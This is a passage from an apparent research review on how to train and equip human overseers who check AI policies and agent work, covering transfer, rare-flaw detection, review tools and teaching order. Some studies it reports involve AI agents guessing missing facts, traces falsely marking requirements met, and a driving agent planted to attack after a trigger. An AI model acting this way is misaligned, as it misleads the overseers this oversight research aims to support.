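5. Carry out the decision, evaluate it and update it.

Students had four weekly 45-minute sessions. The written prompts for the procedure became shorter each time and then disappeared. In one of the final tests, the students who had used the chatbot judged ten pieces of AI advice without prompts. Some of the advice was sound. The rest contained a factual error, ignored a constraint, conflicted with the person's values or lacked necessary information.

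The scoring measures detection better than a simple count of rejections would. To get credit, a student had to respond appropriately to the advice, reach a judgement that fitted the case and give an adequate explanation, so someone who rejected everything would do badly. The comparison is also fairer than in the French study, because all the classes had the same teaching time and only some learned the procedure.

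The registration gives no results. According to it, Xiong fixed the answer key in February, before the trial began, but the late registration makes this harder for outsiders to verify. Dropout was also higher among students who had only the chatbot. Of these 120 students, 103 completed a test of how they revised their judgements after AI advice, compared with 114 of the 120 who had both the chatbot and TRACE. If weaker students were more likely to drop out, this difference would make TRACE look less effective than it was.

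TRACE is also very general, like the checklist that failed to help Porter and colleagues' reviewers. So even if TRACE's results are disappointing, a more specific procedure might still help, such as comparing every number in an AI's solution with the conditions of the problem.

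## Why do gains from training fade or fail to transfer?

Most training studies test people soon after the lesson, on cases much like the ones they practised, but an overseer's work differs from training in several ways at once. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), Barnett and Ceci argue that researchers did not specify what "far" meant in "far transfer", the use of learning in very different situations, so a century of research failed to settle whether it occurs. They describe nine dimensions along which training and later use can differ. Three concern what people transfer: the kind of skill, the change in performance it should bring, and the demands on memory. The other six concern the subject, place, time, purpose, social setting and form of the task.

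Four of these dimensions matter most for policy review:

| Dimension | In a course | At work |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A robot on a grid | A bank's rules for loans |
| Kind of skill | Finding a flaw the course has explained | Finding a flaw nobody has described |
| Time | Minutes or days after the lesson | Months or years later |
| Memory | The lesson has just shown which check to use | Nothing prompts the overseer to use that check |

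Barnett and Ceci conclude that there is substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions, but that nobody has tested many of the conditions that matter. They also think it is misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer. This may be why, according to *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer*, some specialists argue that transfer is very hard to find and others that it is everywhere. Whether training in policy review transfers is an open question on all four dimensions, because Hurley and colleagues trained and tested participants in one session, on the same game.

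### A solution people remembered but did not use

Gick and Holyoak (1980) tested the effect of a prompt in *Analogical Problem Solving*. They asked students how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to do this would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that they are strong only where they meet. Without help, only 4 of 50 students thought of this.

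In another experiment, 27 students memorised three stories for what they believed was a test of recall. One story was about a general who wanted to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads would explode under a large force, so he sent small groups down different roads to arrive at the same time. After a short break, the students received the tumour problem. Gick and Holyoak told 12 of them that one of the stories might provide a hint.

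Eleven of these 12 students found the solution, compared with 3 of the other 15. Two of those three gave partial answers and said they had not thought of using the stories. Both groups had recalled about three-quarters of the general's story, so forgetting does not explain the difference.

The groups were small, but later work supports the finding. In *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, Bauernschmidt replicated the benefit of a hint. According to Pedone et al. (2001), about 10% of people in Gick and Holyoak's experiments with verbal stories solved the problem without a story, about 30% solved it after reading one, and another 50% or so solved it once they had a hint.

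Even students who invented the general's plan themselves often failed to use it. In another experiment, 22 of 45 students came up with the plan, but only nine of those 22 then solved the tumour problem, although the instructions said that the first problem might help.

### Learning what the flaws look like

People are much less likely to use an earlier solution unprompted when the two problems look different and come from different subjects (Catrambone and Holyoak, 1989). An overseer who has studied the hospital robot could therefore miss the same flaw in a loan system. For example, the specification might require the system to pay out each loan within 30 days and to check the applicant's income within 30 days. Neither rule requires the check to come first, so the system may pay out the money before the check shows that the applicant cannot repay it. The loan system has no ward or pharmacy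 to remind the overseer of the robot's flaw.

A course can make this worse by using only one setting. If every example of a flaw in the order of events involves a robot fetching something, learners can do well by looking for robots that fetch things. Showing the same flaw in a robot, a loan system and a hospital rota would make that shortcut less useful.

### Forgetting without further use

Skills also fade when people don't use them. The medical students who learned to read ECGs scored 18 percentage points lower on the later test than during the course, though the tests were not identical. The BMJ's trained reviewers had lost most of their measurable advantage after about six months.

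Overseers may be especially likely to forget what they learned in training, because they may go months without seeing a particular kind of flaw. They also get little feedback, since they don't find out that they approved a flawed policy until it causes harm.

Airports deal with this problem by having screeners keep practicing at work. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes Threat Image Projection, a system that many countries require. It adds a fake gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag and notifies screeners immediately when they detect one. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

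### Relying on help that later disappears

People can also do well in training because of support that they won't have later. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) studied 67 people who judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot, judged them again, and then judged four new items alone. The chatbot could search the web and tried to persuade people of the correct answer. Its advice was very reliable because the researchers had removed in advance the items it got wrong.

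Accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points when people used the chatbot. But on the new items that followed, they were 15.3 points less accurate in week 4 than in the first session. Nearly all of this decline was on fake items, and accuracy on real items hardly changed. People were catching fewer fakes while raising about as many false alarms, which means their sensitivity fell.

The evidence that people failed to learn is stronger than the evidence that the chatbot made them worse. Their accuracy before receiving any help in a session was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in the first session, but this difference was not significant (95% confidence interval −15.3 to +1.7). Rani and colleagues suggest that fatigue may have contributed to the larger drop after the conversations. The study also had no group that did the task for a month without AI.

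Many participants thought they were learning. Eighteen of the 67 were sceptical at first but came to believe the chatbot was teaching them. Another participant noticed that the chatbot had done the checking and admitted to being "fairly passive".

He et al. found the opposite with lung scans, where novices who had worked with an AI did better alone afterwards. The kind of help may explain the difference. Their AI outlined suspicious spots, which could teach people where to look on the next scan, whereas evidence from a web search about one headline is little help in judging the next.

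The chatbot's conversation style may also matter. When it asked guiding questions, people tended to detect fakes better alone afterwards (a correlation of 0.29), though they did slightly worse during the conversation. MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* adds that people tended to do worse alone when the chatbot gave away the answer immediately. But the researchers examined many strategies, and the guiding-question result was barely significant (p = 0.047). Only an experiment that assigned people to different styles could show that questions cause better learning.

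### People miss more flaws when flaws are rare

A trained skill may also work less well when flaws are rare. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the proportion of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, expert readers missed 30% of cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers when they saw them in a set with many other cancers.

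Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one (*g* = −1.80), but their sensitivity did not change significantly. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the average may overstate the shift. The results still suggest that people can tell targets from other items as well as before but demand stronger evidence before reporting one.

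Feedback after every case made this shift larger. When flaws are rare, most feedback confirms that the reviewer was right to approve, so the reviewer learns to expect no flaws. Practice with feedback could therefore have the same unwanted effect if flaws are as rare in the practice cases as in real ones.

Practice with frequent targets can improve later detection of rare ones. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues with airport screeners, threats were rare in the first three sets of bags, common in the fourth and rare again in the last. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that screeners detected more threats in the fourth set and that the improvement carried over to the last. Of the seven remedies Wolfe's group had earlier tried in the laboratory, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked. However, *Individual differences predict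 low prevalence visual search performance* notes that these bursts also increased false alarms.

Becker and colleagues tested how far the benefit extends. Students searched for two rare targets, a T among Ls and an O among Qs. In one condition, they were first given 50 extra practice trials with feedback, all containing the same target, such as the T. Students then found more Ts in the real trials but no more Os. When a target appeared in only a fifth of the practice trials, detection of it did improve a little. Eye tracking in a later experiment showed that people looked first at items resembling the target they had practised most.

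Changing the question can also help. In three experiments, *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* asked people to pick the item most like the target every time, whether or not a target was present. The prevalence effect disappeared without any training. But this procedure always flags something, and Becker and colleagues report that the effect returned when other researchers asked people to decide whether their pick was really a target. Overseers could name the weakest rule in every policy, but they would still have to decide whether to reject it.

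In these experiments, people look at pictures, often for only a few seconds. Nobody appears to have measured the prevalence effect in people who reason about specifications, so its size in policy review is unknown.

### What a training score means when 1% of policies are flawed

The reviewer described earlier, who finished a course with a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 45%, now has to judge 10,000 real policies, of which 100 (1%) are flawed. If both rates stay the same, the reviewer catches 75 flawed policies, misses 25 and wrongly flags 4,455 of the 9,900 sound ones.

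The table compares this result with a training set of the same size in which half the policies are flawed. The last column shows what could happen if the prevalence effect made the reviewer more cautious about saying "flawed", raising their threshold by one unit on the z scale while d′ stayed at 0.80.

| | Training set, half flawed | Real policies, same threshold | Real policies, higher threshold |
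|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed policies | 5,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Flaws caught | 3,750 | 75 | 37 |
| Flaws missed | 1,250 | 25 | 63 |
| Sound policies flagged | 2,250 | 4,455 | About 1,290 |
| Flagged policies that are flawed | 62.5% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Correct verdicts | 65% | 55% | 86% |

A reviewer's "flawed" verdict is right more than half the time in training, but only about once in 60 times at work, even with the same skill and threshold. If a colleague needs an hour to check each flagged policy, the organisation will spend about 59 hours on false alarms for every flaw it catches. After so many false alarms, colleagues may stop taking the reviewer's objections seriously.

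Accuracy also becomes a misleading measure. With the higher threshold, the reviewer gives far more correct verdicts but misses more than twice as many flaws. A reviewer who approved every policy without reading it would be right 99% of the time.

A set in which half the policies are flawed is still useful for training, because it gives learners many flaws to find and can measure d′ efficiently. To predict results at work, an organisation also needs to estimate how common flawed policies are there and run a test with about the same proportion. That test has to be large, because if 1% of policies are flawed, a set of 200 would contain only about two.

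### New models and unfamiliar flaws

AI review is a particularly hard case because the models people review keep changing. A course takes time to write and test, and developers may replace the model it describes before the first learners finish, so some lessons become less useful. The chatbot in Rani and colleagues' study sometimes told people to look for odd shadows or lighting in fake pictures, but a better image generator may not make those mistakes. Similarly, Rani and colleagues say that "prebunking", which teaches people about misleading techniques in advance, requires teachers to anticipate the techniques and often generalises poorly.

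An unfamiliar flaw is also likely to be rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which 30 of the 78 illegal items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these rare items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. If policies improve, the remaining flaws will become rarer, and reviewers may miss a larger share of them.

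Some flaws stay the same when the model changes. For example, a specification that fails to enforce the order of two events is flawed whatever system follows it. Training overseers to recognize what rules permit should therefore stay useful for longer than training them to spot one system's typical mistakes.

### General procedures that did transfer

Some training has transferred to quite different tasks. Children who had learned to debug programs became better at correcting written instructions. Rani and colleagues cite research in which lessons on fallacies (common errors of argument) made people better at detecting fake news.

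Gick and Holyoak's results suggest why a procedure might transfer better than an example. Most of their students could use the general's solution once prompted, and a procedure can serve as that prompt. A reviewer whose procedure is to ask which rule puts each pair of events in the right order can ask this about the loan system without remembering the robot, but still has to remember to use the procedure.

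Learners can also prepare for unfamiliar threats by studying what is safe. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* describes training novices to recognise permitted items instead of weapons, then testing them on threats they had not seen in training. The idea is that someone who can quickly rule out ordinary objects will notice whatever is left. People learning to review policies could study how sound specifications guarantee success. They might then notice when a new specification does not, even if they had never seen its particular flaw.

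## Would better tools help overseers more than training?

An organisation could change what reviewers see, rather than train them, so that the job takes less skill. Participants in Hurley and colleagues' experiment had to think up trajectories themselves, and often built ones that won. If software generated edge cases, a reviewer would only have to recognise a failure.

### Judging cases instead of formulas

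Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, describe a tool called pick, which helps people choose the right formula without having to read it. It handles linear temporal logic, access-control policies (rules about who may see or change what) and regular expressions (patterns that describe text, such as valid dates). It works like this:

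1. The user describes in plain English what the formula should do.
2. A language model or another source supplies several candidate formulas, usually about four.
3. The software finds concrete cases on which the candidates disagree, and shows them two at a time.
4. The user accepts or rejects each case. Accepting a case counts in favour of every candidate that allows it and against every candidate that forbids it. Rejecting a case counts against every candidate that allows it.
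5. A candidate drops out after two votes against it. The process ends when only one candidate remains and has enough votes in its favour, or when none remain.

Suppose the candidates were the two specifications for the hospital robot. The loose one lets the robot visit the pharmacy and the ward in either order, while the strict one requires a visit to the ward after the pharmacy.

| Trajectory shown | Reviewer's answer | Loose specification | Strict specification |
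|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy at step 3, ward at step 9 | Accept | One vote for | One vote for |
| Ward at step 3, pharmacy at step 9, then waits there | Reject | One vote against | No change |
| Ward at step 3, pharmacy at step 10, then waits there | Reject | Second vote against, so it drops out | No change |

The reviewer finds the flaw without ever asking which rule puts the visits in order.

Prasad and colleagues tested pick on people they recruited online, all with some programming experience. For regular expressions and access policies, a control group chose from a list of candidates without seeing any cases. Two other groups used pick, either with the formulas on screen or without them. Each group had 50 people. The table averages the results over the problems in each study:

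| | List only | pick with formulas | pick without formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions, four problems | 40.0% | 63.5% | 70.0% |
| Access policies, three problems | 44.0% | 64.7% | 66.7% |

Both versions of pick beat the list on all seven problems, and each did so significantly on four. Without the tool, experience did little to prevent mistakes. None of the 13 people in the control group who regularly used regular expressions got both of the hardest problems right.

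In one of those problems, no candidate was correct, and about two-thirds of pick users rejected them all, compared with 26% of the control group. With access policies, pick users were also more likely to reject every candidate when one was correct. Wrongly rejecting a policy is usually the safer mistake for an overseer, because the policy goes back to its designers instead of being used.

Prasad and colleagues had 50 people use pick to solve three temporal logic problems by judging examples, without seeing the formulas. They got 56% right, while people who knew the logic got 43% and 44% right on the same problems in two earlier surveys. The difference was significant only for "red is on exactly once", which had also misled people at a research symposium. But the people in those surveys had to write a formula, which is harder than judging examples, so the result doesn't show that novices with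 pick would do better than trained people at the same task.

The tool also depends on which candidate specifications it is given. If every candidate leaves out the order of the robot's visits, they will not differ on it, and pick may never show the trajectory that fails. An overseer usually receives a single specification, so somebody would have to supply the alternatives, perhaps from a catalogue of known misconceptions. The tool would then cover only mistakes somebody has already thought of, as training on planted flaws does.

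### Displaying what an agent did

Many AI agents have no short specification to check. They browse websites or edit files and leave a trace, a record of their steps. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of how to display these traces, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

The first study used a web-browsing agent's existing display, which lists every step with screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent guessed a child's ticket price it could not find, and only three of the six people noticed.

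The second study compared three summaries of the trace. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text with citations, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The study tested the summaries on different tasks, so these figures are only a rough guide. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

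Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the list of requirements and assumptions into a new interface, with links to the relevant steps and a green tick beside each requirement the agent had apparently met. In the third study, each participant judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and half the answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
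| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is two judgements out of 48, and the confidence interval runs from a medium-sized harm to a large benefit (*g* from −0.52 to 0.94). The published averages also imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so they caught no more errors with the new one. Its small advantage came entirely from fewer false alarms.

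The rise in confidence is a bigger worry, although that estimate is uncertain too (*g* = 0.85, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88). The ticks may partly explain the rise, because they were based on the agent's own account. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the reviewer saw a tick. Half the participants also found the interface hard to learn.

### Letting people question an agent

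A reviewer might learn more by choosing which behaviour to look at. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Avni and Amir, 2023) describes a tool that lets people do this with a simulated driving agent. The user picks conditions from menus, such as "starts in lane 1 behind a car and ends in lane 4". The software translates these into temporal logic and plays matching clips.

Thirteen people who had taken a course in AI tried to find out what made a faulty agent change its behaviour. For example, an agent might drive normally until a particular event and then try to hit other cars. Eight used ASQ-IT, and five watched a fixed set of 40 clips that an algorithm had chosen as important and varied.

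All eight ASQ-IT users picked the right trigger from a list of four. In a harder task, they had to propose the trigger themselves and then test their idea. Six revised their first idea, and four of them improved it. Only one of the five people with fixed clips revised their idea, and made it worse. Three of the five dropped a correct idea for a vaguer one.

This suggests that the tool helped people test their ideas, but the groups were tiny. Everyone also knew the agent was faulty, so the study could not measure false alarms. Someone reviewing a new policy would have to suspect a problem before they could write a query about it.

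Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose a stricter test of such tools. Researchers would deliberately break an agent, give a developer one method of explaining its behaviour, and measure how well the agent performs after the repair:

repair score = (repaired − broken) / (original − broken)

If the original agent scored 100, the broken one 40 and the repaired one 85, the repair would have recovered 45 of the 60 lost points, for a repair score of 0.75. The same developer would also attempt the repair without any explanation, to measure how much the method adds.

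The proposal has no results yet, and it would use an AI coding agent as the developer, so a good score would not show that the method helps people. Rachum and colleagues predict that at least one method will make repairs worse by drawing attention to a real symptom that is not the cause. They also cite an encouraging experiment by Olson and colleagues, in which non-experts tried to find a flaw in an agent that played Space Invaders. The flaw was that the agent could not see its own ship. After people saw how the game would have to change for the agent to act differently, the share who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90%.

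### Advice from another AI

An AI system can also help by researching or arguing about the work under review. Recchia and colleagues found no significant overall benefit from showing people arguments for both answers to a question. Their second study gave people much more time. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 difficult questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Half also received a list, written by the same model, of things to look up to check its answer.

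The list didn't help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, and people without it 74%. Experts judged only about 40% of its suggestions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. In both groups, research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when that answer was wrong, and a bonus of $15 per correct answer did not prevent this.

A separate group of ten people did the research without AI help and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. The group was too small to show that the AI lowered people's scores, but its results suggest that some people are much better at checking than others.

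Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people with an AI assistant did better than people or the AI alone. Part of the advantage probably came from people answering the questions they knew the answers to and trusting the AI on the rest. This strategy will work less well as AI systems come to know more of what people know.

Other studies found that AI help improved accuracy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, and reading a debate between two AI systems raised their accuracy from 63% to 70%. But among people with mainstream views, a single AI adviser arguing for one side lowered accuracy from 63% to 56%. Further discussion may raise confidence without improving accuracy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), judges talked to one another after an AI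 debate. Their accuracy stayed at about 62%, while their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%.

AI assistance seems most useful when it finds evidence and lets the reviewer decide. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant for checking debt cases that courts had decided without a defence from the debtor. The assistant pointed reviewers to the relevant documents, and reviewers who used it were 6.0% more accurate than those who didn't. The gains were largest on legal requirements that took a lot of searching to check.

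*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared ten kinds of AI help for people checking facts in AI-written sentences. People relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict and its confidence. Showing them only search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

Results were best when the AI judged the sentences on which it had high confidence and people judged the other 280 of 1,918 with the help of the evidence. Together they were right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

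### Weighing tools against training

A tool that helps new overseers may hinder experienced ones. As the fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study improved with practice, the search results and quotations stopped helping them, and help that included the AI's verdict made them less accurate.

Existing skill also matters when people have tools. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions, but they missed most of these mistakes, usually with high confidence. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the mistakes and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no significant difference.

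Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They fixed 28% of the hidden mistakes before this feedback and 51% after it. That is a larger gain than most of the tools produced, but there was no control group, so we can't tell how much of it came from the feedback rather than from getting used to the tasks. Participants' confidence did not become a better guide to their accuracy.

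For now, tools that find revealing cases or evidence seem more worthwhile than a short course, at least for flaws that software can search for, because they do not rely on overseers remembering a lesson months later. Displays that summarise an agent's work and advisers that argue for a verdict have a weaker record, and can leave people more confident in their mistakes. Training still matters for flaws that the software's designers did not anticipate, and most of these tools require some training to use. For example, everyone who used pick first took a tutorial.

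None of these experiments compared a tool with a course. As with COBPeer, a fair comparison would need to randomly assign overseers to the tool, the course, both or neither. Every group should get the same cases and the same access to other information. The comparison should measure false alarms and confidence as well as flaws caught. Some flaws should be kinds that neither the tool's designers nor the teachers prepared for.

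The comparison should also hold total time constant, including time spent learning. A two-hour course adds 72 seconds per policy for someone who reviews 100 policies, but only about 7 seconds for someone who reviews 1,000. A tool that lengthens every review by a minute adds 60 seconds per policy in both cases.

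## Should overseers study worked examples or practise on cases?

Even with good tools, overseers will need some training, and an organisation has limited time for it. Overseers could spend that time studying finished reviews, attempting cases themselves, or doing both in some order. Researchers have compared these options directly, though not for policy review.

### Examples, problems or both

van Gog, Kester and Paas (2011), in *Effects of worked examples, example-problem, and problem-example pairs on novices' learning*, taught secondary school students to find faults in electrical circuits. The students were new to the task, and each worked through four training tasks. One group studied four worked examples and another solved four problems. The other two groups alternated, starting with either an example or a problem.

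Students who started with an example did better on the test than students who only solved problems, and found the lesson less mentally demanding. It made no difference whether they studied only examples or alternated between examples and problems. Students who started with a problem did no better than those who only solved problems, which is odd because they still studied two examples.

They may have lost confidence when they failed the opening problem and then paid less attention to the example. van Harsel, Hoogerheide and colleagues, in *Examples, practice problems, or both* (2020), examined this by asking students about their confidence after each task. In one experiment, 157 engineering students did four tasks on estimating the area under a curve. In the other, 105 people did a longer sequence of eight tasks. The table shows how each group's test results compared with those of people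 who only solved problems:

| Sequence | Circuit faults, four tasks | Area under a curve, four tasks | Longer sequence, eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | Better | Better | Better |
| Example before each problem | Better | Better | No clear difference |
| Problem before each example | No clear difference | Better | No clear difference |

Other attempts to replicate the advantage of starting with an example have had mixed results. A small meta-analysis that van Harsel and colleagues cite found an average *d* of 0.35 in favour of putting the example before the problem, but the effect varied a lot between studies. *Effects of identical example-problem and problem-example pairs on learning* (van Gog, 2011) reports a 32-person experiment that used the same problem throughout. People who started with the example did better during the lesson, but those who started with the problem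 had caught up by the test, after studying the example a second time. Seeing a good solution may therefore matter more than whether it comes before the problem.

These comparisons give little reason to add practice at all, since studying only examples did at least as well as alternating. Van Gog, Kester and colleagues (2015) reached a similar conclusion from four experiments in *Testing After Worked Example Study Does Not Enhance Delayed Problem-Solving Performance*. In one, with 120 people, solving a similar problem after an example helped no more than studying another example. The benefit of retrieval practice found in other research may not extend to procedures with many steps.

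However, most of these experiments tested people on problems much like those in the lesson. An overseer also has to recognise which procedure a new case needs.

### The case for trying first

Some researchers recommend the opposite order. In productive failure, a method associated with the learning researcher Manu Kapur, learners attempt a problem before they are taught how to solve it. They usually fail, and a teacher then uses their attempts to explain the right method. Trying first is supposed to make learners recall what they already know, discover what they don't know, and notice the important parts of the solution when they see it.

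A 2021 meta-analysis of 53 studies found that people who tried problems before instruction did better on tests of understanding and transfer than people who were taught first (*g* = 0.36, 95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51). The order made almost no difference to how well people carried out procedures (*g* = −0.03). Trying first worked better when learners produced several solutions, worked in groups, and then had a lesson that built on their attempts.

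In about half of the 166 comparisons, the groups differed in more than the order of teaching. For example, they might have had different teachers. These comparisons included an average of 77% of the productive failure method's recommended features, compared with 32% in the stricter experiments. The best evidence for the full method therefore comes mostly from the weaker designs.

The meta-analysis also gives an estimate of 0.87 after accounting for publication bias. That method uses only statistically significant results and tends to overestimate when true effects vary, so the average of 0.36 is a safer guide.

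Results slightly favoured instruction first over trying first for children in the second to fifth grades and for general skills, such as designing a fair experiment. Chase and Klahr suggest that the result for general skills may arise because students try to produce a good outcome instead of finding out what causes it, and the task gives them no sign that this is the wrong goal.

Policy reviewers can easily make the same mistake by drawing winning trajectories when they should be looking for a losing one. An overseer's failure will probably be productive only if a teacher then shows them the losing trajectory they missed.

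### The reply from cognitive load researchers

Ashman, Kalyuga and Sweller (2019), in *Problem-solving or Explicit Instruction*, argue that the best order for problem-solving and explicit instruction depends on element interactivity, the number of things a learner must consider together. To find the most efficient of several light bulbs, a child has to identify the energy going in and the light coming out, divide the light by the energy, convert the result to a percentage, and compare it with the other bulbs. Ashman and colleagues count eight interacting elements in this task, about twice what people can usually process at once.

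They tested this task on children aged about ten. All the children attended the same 25-minute lesson, but a randomly chosen half tried the problems for 15 minutes before it and the rest tried them afterwards. A second experiment, with different children, added another calculation. The tests were six days after the lesson in the first experiment and one day after in the second.

| | Lesson first | Problems first | Effect size, *d* |
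|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, similar questions | 71% | 50% | 0.56 |
| First experiment, transfer questions | 41% | 30% | 0.47 (not significant) |
| Second experiment, similar questions | 65% | 45% | 0.57 |
| Second experiment, transfer questions | 56% | 38% | 0.56 |

These differences are substantial, and only the order of teaching varied. But the children were in the age range for which the meta-analysis also found no benefit from trying first, so the two results conflict less than they seem. Both experiments used complicated tasks, so they don't show that element interactivity caused the difference.

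Two other studies don't clearly support either side. Loibl, Tillema and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of contrasting cases during problem solving prior to and after instruction*, found that students carried out procedures better if they had instruction first, but that delaying instruction did not by itself improve their understanding. Chen, Woolcott and Kalyuga, in *Comparing alternative sequences of examples and problem-solving tasks*, found that the order of examples and problems made no difference to students' knowledge of concepts at either of two levels of element interactivity.

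The evidence for trying first is therefore strongest when older learners need to understand an idea, the task isn't overwhelming, and a good lesson follows. The evidence favours starting with instruction or examples when beginners need to learn a complicated procedure.

### When examples stop helping

A detailed example can hinder someone who already knows the method, because they have to read an explanation they don't need. Support that helps novices becomes less useful, or even harmful, as people learn more, which psychologists call the expertise reversal effect.

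The most recent meta-analysis of this effect, by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier and colleagues (2025), covers 60 studies and almost 6,000 people. According to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, people with little prior knowledge learned more with more support (*d* = 0.505), while people with a lot of prior knowledge learned more with less support (*d* = −0.428). If scores follow a bell curve, the average expert with more support would outscore only about 33% of experts with less.

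The effect was strongest in higher education, the setting closest to professional training. But the difference between novices and experts is gradual, so teachers can't use the meta-analysis to determine exactly when to stop using examples.

*The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples on Primary School Students’ Scientific Achievement* (2026) cites an exception in which worked examples of mathematical argument were particularly effective for students who already knew more. This could matter for policy review, which also involves building an argument.

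Evidence conflicts on who benefits from examples that contain mistakes. *The influence of the order and congruency of correct and erroneous worked examples* describes one study in which learners with very little knowledge did better with correct examples and those who knew a lot did better with erroneous ones. In another study, erroneous examples helped only people who knew less.

### Removing the help one step at a time

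Fading is a way to move from examples to practice as learners improve. The learner first studies a complete solution, then solves similar problems with fewer and fewer of the steps filled in.

For the earlier problem about drawing a red ball and then a white one, the full example gives the chance of each draw and multiplies them. A new problem, with different numbers of balls, might give both chances and leave the multiplication to the learner. The next might give only the chance of the first draw, and the last would give none of the steps.

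The encyclopedia article *Expertise reversal effect* distinguishes two versions of fading. In fixed fading, the teacher decides in advance when to remove each step. In adaptive fading, a step disappears once the learner has shown they understand it, so fast learners don't have to keep reading explanations. The article reports that even fixed fading works better than ordinary problem solving. Ashman and colleagues also say there is considerable evidence for fading.

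### Explaining more and practising less

Learners can also spend part of their practice time explaining their answers, which leaves less time for solving problems. *Practice Less, Explain More* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which reports the calculus experiment mentioned earlier, measured this trade-off with 92 people in the United States. Everyone had 60 minutes to practise and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The control group then moved on to the next problem. A second group chose an explanation from a menu after each problem, and a third wrote one and received feedback from a language model.

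| | Control | Menu | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 29 | 35 | 28 |
| Problems completed | 58.9 | 43.8 | 16.9 |
| Score before practice | 75.2% | 75.4% | 76.0% |
| Score after practice | 84.6% | 81.3% | 85.2% |

People who wrote explanations completed 71% fewer problems than the control group but improved about as much. The experiment was too small to show that the two methods were equally good, since the published result is compatible with the explanation group scoring anywhere from about 7 points lower to 9 points higher than the control group.

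The main benefit was on questions that asked whether a function was differentiable at a point (roughly, whether its graph has a single definite slope there) but did not give enough information about the slope to tell. The correct answer was "not enough information". People who had practised writing explanations scored 11.9 percentage points higher than the control group on explaining why (*d* = 0.44, 95% confidence interval 1.2 to 22.6 points). They also chose the correct answer more often, but that difference was not significant.

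This result is relevant to policy review because reviewers have to notice what a specification leaves out. But each test had only two such questions, and everyone took the final test straight after practising. People who wrote explanations also received more feedback than the others, so the feedback could have caused the benefit. A language model also marked the final explanations, and the people who had practised writing explanations had just spent an hour learning what a language model would accept.

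There is little evidence that the benefits of self-explanation last. Rittle-Johnson, Loehr and Durkin (2017), in *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning*, combined experiments that compared people who were asked to explain with people who were not:

| Skill | Effect on the same day | Effect one week to one month later |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a procedure | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Understanding concepts | 0.33 | −0.05 |
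| Adapting a procedure to new problems | 0.46 | 0.32 |

All three immediate effects were significant. Of the delayed effects, only the one on adapting procedures was significant, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.63. This is encouraging because overseers need to adapt procedures, but only nine experiments tested people after a delay. Only seven took place in real classes, including the experiment on reading mathematical proofs in which Hodds and colleagues found a benefit after 20 days.

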